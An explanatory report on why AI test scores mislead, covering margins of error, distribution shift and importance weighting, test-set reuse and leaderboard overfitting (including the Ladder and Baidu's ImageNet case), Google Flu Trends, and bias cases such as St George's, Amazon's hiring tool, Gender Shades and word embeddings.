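# Four ways deployed AI systems fail outside their tests: outdated knowledge, changed inputs, benchmark gaming and inherited bias

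## How AI systems are tested, and four ways a good score misleads

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all work this way, and most people today use "artificial intelligence" (AI) to mean such systems. Because no one wrote the rules, developers can't simply read them to check whether they are right. They judge a system mostly by testing it on cases whose answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. Buyers and regulators rely on that count when deciding whether to trust the system with real work.

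A good test score can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Four causes of this gap recur: the system's knowledge may be out of date, the cases it meets in use may differ from those in its test, its score may reflect preparation for the test, or the system may have learned the unfairness in its training records.

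### Training, testing and deployment

The simplest kind of system to test is a classifier, which sorts cases into fixed categories. Suppose a company wants one to screen CVs. The company has 10,000 old job applications, each with the applicant's CV and the recruiters' decision to invite or reject. Its engineers randomly pick 9,000 as training data, the examples from which the system learns. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the screener until its outputs match the recruiters' decisions on those CVs as closely as possible. The engineers keep the other 1,000 out of training as a held-out test, because a system could match every decision in its training data by storing the answers, which would be no help with a new applicant.

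Developers usually set aside some of the training examples as a third pile, called validation data. They use it to compare versions of the system, and turn to the test data only when they have settled on a final version (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*). The company then deploys the screener to sort real applications. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so the screener can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. Suresh and Guttag call the cases behind training and testing the "development population" and the cases after deployment the "use population", and they warn that the two may differ.

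A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict text. Developers collect and filter a huge amount of text from the internet, then train the model on it for weeks or months, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they turn the text predictor into an assistant using worked examples, human ratings or automatic rewards for correct answers. They often also connect it to tools such as a search engine or a command line. A model that uses such tools to act in steps is called an agent.

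A language model is harder to test than a screener, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives two of the reasons in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. First, a language model will attempt almost any task, so developers need many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) and a way to combine the results. Second, the training text comes from the web in bulk, and whoever runs the test neither knows nor controls what it includes. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not.

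Marking is also less clear-cut, because a free-text answer may need a judge, whereas the screener's output either matches the recruiters' decision or does not. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer, and 17.1% at least partly on another language model as the judge. An agent's score also depends on the test setup, meaning the software, instructions and tools around the model.

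### What a score of 90% means

Suppose the screener agrees with the recruiters on 900 of the 1,000 held-out CVs. Its score is 90%, though a different thousand would have given a slightly different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies textbook statistics to this problem by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that nobody sees. The standard error is, roughly, the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the true rate in the whole pool. With a score of p on n questions, it comes to

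√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) ≈ 0.0095,

or a little under one percentage point. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 1.9 points, and so a range from 88.1% to 91.9%. If the engineers repeated the whole exercise with many fresh samples, about 95 in every 100 of the ranges they computed would contain the true rate.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many CVs. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 problems, a score of 90% would have a margin of about 4.6 points. The margin also grows when questions come in related groups, since ten questions about one passage of text provide less information than ten questions about ten passages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating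 the questions as independent. If the thousand CVs overlapped as much, perhaps because many came from near-identical applicants for the same few posts, the margin would rise from 1.9 points to 5.7.

*New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. For the fixed questions, the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently on another try. For the wider set, the score also depends on which questions happened to be chosen for the test, so the margin of error is larger. A difference between two models can therefore be reliable on the benchmark's own questions but not on similar ones. A company that buys a screener cares about accuracy on the wider set, because it already knows what happened to the thousand old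 applicants.

Benchmark builders often skip these steps. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results, and 17.1% used random sampling to choose any of their questions. About 39% drew at least in part on whatever data were easy to get. Scores on such data can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators. Its problems contain numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so a score on them is a poor guide to performance on problems with larger numbers.

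Even a correct margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases were picked for the test. For the 90% to carry over to real applicants, three other conditions must hold. The test cases must resemble the cases in use, in kind and in proportion. The developers must not have fitted the system to the test cases, on purpose or by accident. And the answer key must be right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the answers in ten popular test sets were wrong, which is more than the screener's margin of error. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the systems, so the errors affected the scores more than the comparisons. A bigger test does not help with any of the three conditions. With a million CVs from the wrong country, the margin of error would be tiny, but the score would still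 be wrong for the real applicants.

### The four failures

**Outdated knowledge.** The company's records end in 2022. They come from years when its recruiters prized experience with a certain accounting package, so the screener learned to favour it. By 2026 the company has dropped the package and wants people who know its replacement. The screener still invites the wrong applicants, yet its score on the held-out CVs is still 90%, because those CVs are as old as the training data. The first condition held when the engineers ran the test, but it no longer does. A language model in the same job would also have a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. It may hold stale knowledge, meaning facts that were true when someone wrote the training text but no longer are. For example, it might require a licence that the law has since abolished.

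Temporal blindness is a failure to allow for time that has passed. A model may treat what it learned before its cutoff as current, or an agent may look something up and later rely on the result without considering how long ago it checked. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for the second form, as does *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which lists research on dated facts separately. A screening agent with this second fault might check on Monday that a post is open and tell an applicant on Friday that it still is. Repeating a lookup unnecessarily, such as for the radius of the Earth, also counts. Cheng and colleagues compared 18 models' choices about when to check again with people's judgments. Even with a time stamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%.

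**Changed inputs.** Now suppose the records are up to date, but the company opens an office abroad, where applicants hold other degrees and lay out their CVs differently. This is a distribution shift, meaning that kinds of input or correct answers occur more or less often in use than they did in training or testing. How much harm the shift does depends on what the screener learned. Suppose most of the applicants the recruiters liked came through one agency, which put every CV into a two-column template. The screener may have learned to favour two-column CVs. That would be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Testing on held-out CVs would not reveal the problem, because they come from the same pile and the template predicts invitations there too. The shortcut would stop working abroad, where the agency has no clients.

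**Benchmark gaming.** In the third version of the story, the engineers build twenty screeners, score them all on the same thousand CVs and keep the best. Suppose each would agree with the recruiters on 88% of new CVs. Some will score higher on this thousand by luck, and if their luck were independent, the best would score about 90%, overstating its accuracy by two points. In practice, versions of one system tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which makes the inflation smaller. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues found that a decade of reusing test data had done little or no damage on several popular benchmarks, most of them classification tasks.

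Copies of the test in the training data are a more direct threat. If some people applied to the company twice, one CV may be among the nine thousand used for training and the other among the thousand used for testing. Liao and colleagues cite a check of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set; without the duplicates, performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms. The presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data is called contamination, and it is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the web. Benchmark gaming is a wider term for anything that, intentionally or not, raises a benchmark score without a matching gain in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The obvious defence is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) set out a programme that tests volunteers'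 models on unseen data in a sealed-off environment.

**Inherited bias.** Inherited bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, learned from its training data. Suppose the records are recent, the applicants similar and the test untouched, but the recruiters had for years turned down women whose CVs were as good as those of the men they invited. Their decisions are both the training data and the answer key, so a screener scores higher by marking women down than by treating equal CVs equally. A screener that scored 1,000 out of 1,000 would have copied the recruiters' unfairness in full. Adverse impact is a separate measure and easier to establish. It means that one group's selection rate is much lower than the most favoured group's, whatever the cause.

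Something close to this happened at St George's, a medical school in London. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a member of staff wrote a program for the first sift of applicants and adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's. The staff member tuned it by hand, whereas a modern system would learn from the records. By 1982 the program made all the initial selections. Four years later two senior lecturers complained that it discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. According to the account, the program added no new bias to what was already there. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988).

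At St George's, the answer key was wrong because the panel's gradings were a poor measure of merit. Cases are harder when the records are accurate and the problem is in the world they describe. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Testing against the data can't determine whether the results should show that proportion, because the answer depends on what the search is for.

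### How the four overlap

These failures can overlap. Outdated knowledge is a distribution shift over time, in which the right answer to the same question changes. Suresh and Guttag treat shifts of place and time together, noting that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis and that thirty-year-old data from Boston may not represent Boston today. Bias and distribution shift can also be hard to tell apart, since a group may get worse results simply because the training data included too few examples of it.

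The four failures are also not a standard taxonomy. Liao and colleagues, drawing on 107 earlier surveys, divide evaluation failures into problems within a single benchmark, such as wrong labels or reused test sets, and problems in carrying a result over to other tasks. Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm, arranged by the stage of development at which each arises. This report focuses on these four because each can leave a test score high while the system fails in use, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag give the example of two imagined colleagues who find that their systems perform worse for women. The first improves her smile detector by collecting more pictures of women. The second tries the same fix on a system that rates job candidates, but adding more records of women doesn't help, because the ratings in the new records come from the same kind of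 human judgment as the old ones.

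## Changing data and reused test sets, 2000 to 2015

Changed inputs were the first of the four failures to have a mathematical theory. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, contains much of it. "Dataset shift" is an older name for distribution shift. The preface gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may look different.

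### Three kinds of distribution shift

Here x is an input, such as an email, and y is its correct answer, such as "spam". The cases a system meets depend on p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), how often each answer is right for a given input. Their product is p(x, y), the share of cases with that input and that answer. It is also the product of p(y), how common each answer is, and p(x | y), how often each input occurs among cases with that answer. A distribution shift is any change in p(x, y), and the remedy depends on which of these factors changed.

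**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs alone ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input):

p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_use(y | x) = p_train(y | x).

Amos Storkey, who wrote the book's opening chapter, gives the example of predicting lung cancer from a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone with a given habit.

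**Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is:

p_use(y) ≠ p_train(y), but p_use(x | y) = p_train(x | y).

Storkey calls this "prior probability shift" and uses spam as the example. Suppose a certain word appears in 40% of spam and 2% of ordinary email. If half of all email is spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 95%. In an inbox where only 10% of email is spam, the same calculation gives 69%. A filter trained on the first inbox would give that message far too high a probability of being spam in the second, although spam looks the same in both. Anyone who knows the new spam rate can redo the calculation. If the rate is unknown, they can estimate it from the unsorted emails, since an inbox full of typical spam words is unlikely to have a spam rate near zero. Engineers sometimes cause label shift on purpose. To train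 a system on rare events such as loan defaults, they may discard most of the ordinary cases, and they must correct the system's probabilities afterwards.

**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input:

p_use(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x).

The company that dropped its accounting package is an example, because a CV that deserved an invitation in 2022 deserves a rejection in 2026. The CVs may look the same as before, so a company that monitors only its incoming applications would not notice the change. Label shift also alters p(y | x), as the fall from 95% to 69% shows, but people usually reserve "concept shift" for changes that no adjustment of the frequencies would explain.

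### Correcting a test score with weights

If only the inputs have changed, an old test can still give the right score for the new setting. Let a(x) be the chance that the system is right on input x. That chance depends on the system's output and on p(y | x), and under covariate shift neither has changed. Accuracy in use is therefore the sum, over all inputs, of p_use(x) × a(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by p_train(x) gives

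accuracy in use = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × a(x).

This is an average over the old distribution, which supplied the test cases, so the engineers can keep the old test. They count each case p_use(x)/p_train(x) times instead of once and take the average as before. These ratios are called importance weights.

Suppose a system is right on 95% of common inputs and 60% of rare ones, and 900 of its 1,000 test cases are common. It gets 855 common cases and 60 rare ones right, for a score of 91.5%. If common and rare inputs are equally frequent in use, its accuracy there is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Weighting the test cases gives the same figure without collecting new answers. The weight for each type of case is its share of inputs in use divided by its share of the test, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, for common cases and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for rare ones. The weighted number of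 right answers is 855 × 0.556 + 60 × 5 ≈ 775 out of 1,000, or 77.5%.

The new score is less precise because half of it depends on only 100 rare cases. With the counts fixed at 900 and 100, the 95% margin of error rises from 1.6 points to 4.9.

The weights come from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which applies them to training instead of testing. A straight line can't fit curved data everywhere, so it is better to fit the stretch where the new inputs will fall, and the weights achieve this. Shimodaira proved that, with enough data, p_use(x)/p_train(x) is the best weight when the model is too simple to match the true relationship, while equal weights are best when the model can match it. For samples of moderate size, the best choice lies in between.

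Storkey doubts that covariate shift requires changing the model itself. He argues that other people's smoking habits have no bearing on one person's risk, so a good model of p(y | x) gives the same prediction whatever happens to p(x). On his view, weighting saves effort by letting a simple model do well in one region, but a sufficiently flexible model would not need it. This seems right for training, and today's models are very flexible. But the old test score still wouldn't apply to the new inputs, since the system in the example would score 91.5% on the old mix and 77.5% on the new one.

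Weighting fails completely for inputs that never occurred in the old data, because p_train(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the test contains no such cases to count more heavily. If 20% of the inputs in use are of a new kind, and the rest are half common and half rare, the system's accuracy could be anything from 62% to 82%. In another chapter of the book, Shai Ben-David gives an extreme example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer, yes or no, depends only on the hundredth decimal digit. The answer is yes for every number in training and no for every number in use. The rule never changes, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense, but a system that always answers yes is right every time in training and wrong every time in use. Both sets of numbers are spread so evenly that no simple cut-off would reveal a difference between them.

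Ben-David also proves that, under covariate shift, the error rate in use is at most the old error rate plus the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of inputs. In the example above, common inputs fell from 90% to 50%, so the limit is 8.5% + 40% = 48.5%, while the actual error rate was 22.5%. Ben-David notes that the limit can be far above the actual error rate, and that a finite sample is generally not enough to estimate the difference reliably.

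Under concept shift, weighting fails without warning. Suppose the mix stays at 90/10, but the right answer to every common yes-or-no question flips. Every weight equals 1, so the weighted score is still 91.5%, but true accuracy falls to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. Only new cases labeled with the new answers would reveal the problem.

### Image collections that a program can tell apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured how much such shifts mattered in computer vision. At the time, researchers trained and tested object recognisers on a handful of public image collections, most of which were meant to sample the visual world as widely as possible. If the collections had done so, it would be hard to tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections and trained a simple classifier to identify the source.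 It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training data.

Some of this was to be expected, because one collection had more city streets and another more countryside. So they repeated the experiment using only cars cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier identified the source 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet, a much larger collection gathered from the web, had a lot of racing cars.

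They then trained car recognisers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when a system ranks the pictures with a car above those without one. Recognisers averaged 53.4% on their own collection and 27.5% on the other five. For recognising people, the average fell from 43.7% to 23.4%. Some collections are easier than others, which distorts the results for single recognisers. One trained on PASCAL, a standard benchmark, did better at finding people in other collections than in its own. But each collection counts equally as a test in both averages, so difficulty can't explain the overall fall. Among the car recognisers, the one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

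Torralba and Efros suggest several causes, which involve different kinds of shift. Collectors choose different scenes and photographers favour certain angles, which changes the inputs. People who label pictures also disagree about what counts as, say, "grass" or "lawn", which is closer to concept shift. The least studied cause was the choice of pictures without the object. A system trained to find boats may learn to find water instead, unless its training data include plenty of rivers and lakes with no boats. When Torralba and Efros added car-free pictures from the other collections to the test, performance fell by a relative 16% to 20% on three of the six collections.

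Adding training pictures from other collections helped a system much less than adding pictures from the collection it would be tested on. By one estimate, for a system tested on the PASCAL collection, one car picture from the LabelMe collection was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL picture.

Recognisers have improved since 2011, but image collections still differ from one another. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the naming game with modern neural networks and three large, diverse collections. The networks named the correct collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They had not seen the test images before, so memorisation can't explain the result.

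### Google Flu Trends

Image collections differ mainly because different people assembled them, whereas Google Flu Trends was publicly affected by changes in its data over several years. The service, launched in 2008, used what people typed into Google to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors and publishes the official figures one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates were about a day old.

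Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, explain how it worked. Google counted how often people made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week, from 2003. A program tested every search separately to see how well its ups and downs matched the CDC's figures in nine regions. The team then added up the best-matching searches and found that a group of 45 worked best. The final model was a single line,

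logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that belong to the group of 45, logit(P) means the logarithm of P/(1 − P), and ε is the error. The team fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of nine regions.

The held-out test was careful by the standards of the time. The team kept back the 42 most recent weeks, and the estimates for those weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. But the hundred best-matching searches included warning signs. Some were about high school basketball, which is in season in winter, like flu, and the 81st was "oscar nominations", though these were all outside the group of 45. Ginsberg and colleagues also warned that worried but healthy people might search for flu during a scare and push the estimates up.

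Google Flu Trends' first big error was an underestimate. In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1 or "swine flu", spread through the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the amount of illness above the normal level in Google's estimates and in doctors' reports. Google's model detected only 3% of the excess that doctors had reported. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and the CDC, found that people were searching differently. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up almost half of the search volume in the original model, and people made fewer of them during the pandemic than expected for the amount of flu. This was concept shift, because the same number of searches now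 corresponded to much more illness. The pandemic also started in spring, and the model had no training data on flu outside the winter season. The 42 held-out weeks could not have revealed either problem, because they came from another ordinary flu season.

Google replaced the model in September 2009. The new one used about 160 searches, most of them directly about flu, and its training data included the first months of the pandemic. It followed the autumn wave well but then began to overestimate. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13 it predicted more than twice the CDC's figure for doctor visits, and its predicted national peak was three weeks late.

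Correlation, the usual measure of success, hid much of this. For that same winter, Olson and colleagues found that Google's weekly estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the CDC's figures (an R² of 0.90), although the estimated excess illness was 268% of the official level. Correlation measures whether two lines rise and fall together, so a line that is always double the true value can still have a perfect correlation with it. Over longer periods, the correlation weakened once the models were in live use. Nationally, R² fell from 0.91 on the data used for fitting to 0.64 afterwards for the original model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for its replacement.

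Lazer and colleagues blame overfitting and Google's changes to its search engine. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its data as well as real patterns. With 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches were bound to fit by luck, or because they follow the seasons. The original model was, they write, "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google also kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it had started to suggest related searches, which could lead someone who had typed in a general question about flu to search for treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Both changes could produce more flu searches without any more flu, which would be a concept shift caused by Google itself.

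The evidence for this second cause is indirect. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, but Google never published its list of search terms, so outsiders couldn't check which terms caused the errors. The most common explanation at the time was alarming news coverage. Lazer and colleagues accept that it may have contributed in 2012–13, but point out that it can't explain two years of overestimates, and that the model hadn't made such errors during earlier flu scares.

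Their most damaging finding was that a much simpler method, projecting from CDC figures two or three weeks old, was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Its errors were about a third smaller on average. Combining the two methods cut Google's errors by half, so the searches did contain useful information. But the service wasn't regularly corrected against the new figures the CDC published every week. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* notes that Google did recalibrate the model for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a 2021 review of new methods for tracking outbreaks.

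### Overfitting to a reused test set

Picking 45 searches out of 50 million carries the same risk as keeping the best of twenty CV screeners, because the ones selected probably scored well partly through luck.

Suppose 200 people answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 points. The highest of the 200 scores is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above 50%, or about 54%. On 1,000 new questions, the top scorer's expected score is 50% again. Storkey describes the same effect in public health. If officials act in the regions with the highest rates of an illness, those rates will tend to fall the next year even if the measures did nothing.

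The best score from luck alone rises slowly as coin-tossers are added, and with 1,000 of them it is still only about 55%. Scores can be inflated much more when people use each score to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this can happen in contests like those on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to predict answers that the organisers keep secret. A public leaderboard shows the score of each list of answers a team submits. A cheat could submit 200 random lists, keep the hundred or so that score above 50%, and answer each question by majority vote among them. Each of those lists is right slightly more often than chance on the secret answers, and voting adds up these small advantages, so the combined list would score about 60%. With 1,000 random lists, it would score about 71%. The cheat needs no knowledge of the subject, and the combined list would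 be expected to score only 50% on new questions.

In general, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Blum and Hardt simulated it with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The score on those 4,000 rose steadily, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at chance level.

Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% still shows as 70%, and one that scores 71.4% shows as 71%. The random lists in the attack almost never beat the previous best, so the cheat learns almost nothing from them.

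The proof uses the same idea. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of η a team can improve at most about 1/η times. This keeps the number of possible feedback sequences small enough for ordinary statistics to cover them all at once. The resulting error is at most of the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). If the number of submissions grows from 200 to 20,000, this limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2, whereas √(k/n) rises by a factor of ten. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between two submissions. The drawback is that a team no longer gets a score for every attempt.

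Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, but not that it prevents real overfitting, because this contest had very little to prevent. They suggest that honest reuse of a test set often does little damage because people who use it only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. In 2019 other researchers built a new test set for ImageNet to check whether reuse had done damage there.

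The Ladder's guarantee assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If someone held 30 accounts, the test would need to be about 30 times as large.

ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs. They kept the test answers secret and allowed two submissions a week. Torralba and Efros had recommended this type of limit to guard against what they called "creeping overfitting". According to a statement by ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of the submissions came within five days in March.

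The organisers said this could help a team in two ways. The team could try many nearly identical systems and report the one that scored highest by chance. It could also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, although the contest provided separate validation data for that purpose. The organisers called the first advantage "small but potentially significant" and did not try to estimate how much of Baidu's result it explained. They said the result was not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. Baidu dismissed the team's leader after an internal investigation, as CIO reported in *Baidu fires researcher involved in AI contest flap*.

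## Biased records and biased decisions, 2016 to 2020

Starting in 2016, researchers and journalists documented unfairness in the records used by well-known AI systems. Secret answers and submission limits protect a test against teams like Baidu's, but they don't correct unfair records. Bias can enter in four ways. The training data may include too few examples of a group. The answer key may consist of unfair past human decisions. The answer key may measure a proxy, something easier to record than what the developers want to know. The system's own decisions may shape the records that developers later use to train and check it.

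### Too few examples of a group

Training reduces the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. If a group makes up 4% of the examples, halving its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the average error by only 0.4 percentage points. The average score on a test with the same mix of people also hides a small group's high error rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, showed how much a test can miss. They examined three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photo whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They first analyzed two existing collections of test faces. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of the other collection. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

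So they built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist graded the faces on a six-point scale of skin type, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". In spring 2017 the programs had these error rates:

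| Program | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the new benchmark. If Microsoft's error rates are weighted by the mix of people in IJB-A instead, its overall error rate falls from 6.3% to 2.2%, although its error rate for darker-skinned women stays the same.

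Differences in photo quality do not seem to fully explain the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, but the gap also appeared in South Africa's portraits, which were consistent and sharp. South Africa's parliament has both lighter and darker members, and Microsoft's program got 23.8% of the darker women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else.

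A shortage of darker women in the training data is a likely cause, but it is unproven because none of the companies described their data. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so a general shortage of dark-skinned faces can't explain its results. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that people with darker skin may more often have face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

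### Past decisions as the answer key

Amazon's attempt to automate hiring is a well-known modern case of a system that learned from an employer's own records. Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. It describes programs, which Amazon had been building since 2014, that rated applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained them on CVs it had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

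By 2015 Amazon had found that its hiring tool did not rate men and women neutrally for software developer and other technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club or team, and graduates of certain women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* recounts that Amazon had given up by early 2017 because it couldn't be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Reuters also reported that the tool's recommendations were close to random by the end.

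It is less clear that unfair recruiters were to blame. Suppose 800 men and 200 women had applied, and the company had hired 10% of each group. A program that learned which applicants were successful would not mark women down, because they did as well as men. But a program that scored how closely a CV resembled those of the 100 people hired, 80 of whom were men, would mark women down even though the recruiters had been fair. Goodman's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, describes this kind of scoring and argues that it is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon did not publish the tool's design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the bias came from unfair recruiters and how much from scoring by resemblance. There are no published error rates either, so the case is much weaker evidence than *Gender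 Shades*.

### What programs learned from ordinary text

A program can also pick up bias from text that has nothing to do with hiring. In the 2010s, much software for searching or sorting text relied on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of about 300 numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

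Differences between vectors also carry meaning. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied the same arithmetic to "computer programmer" in an embedding trained on Google News articles and got "homemaker". To see how common such results were, they generated 150 pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" and "he" do, and asked ten people in the United States to rate each pair. At least half of the raters considered 29 of the 150 pairs stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

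A year later, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a more systematic test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words faster than the reverse. The version for embeddings uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

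It needs two sets of target words, X and Y (such as flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (such as pleasant and unpleasant words). Each target word w gets a score,

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B.

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.20. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

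d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

A value of 0 means the two sets have the same average association, and the maximum is 2. To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers divided the target words into two equal sets, in principle in every possible way, and calculated how often the difference was larger than the one they had found.

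They applied the test to GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans (1.41). Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81). These effect sizes can't be compared with those from human studies because the subjects are words instead of people. Still, every stereotype the team tested was present in the embedding.

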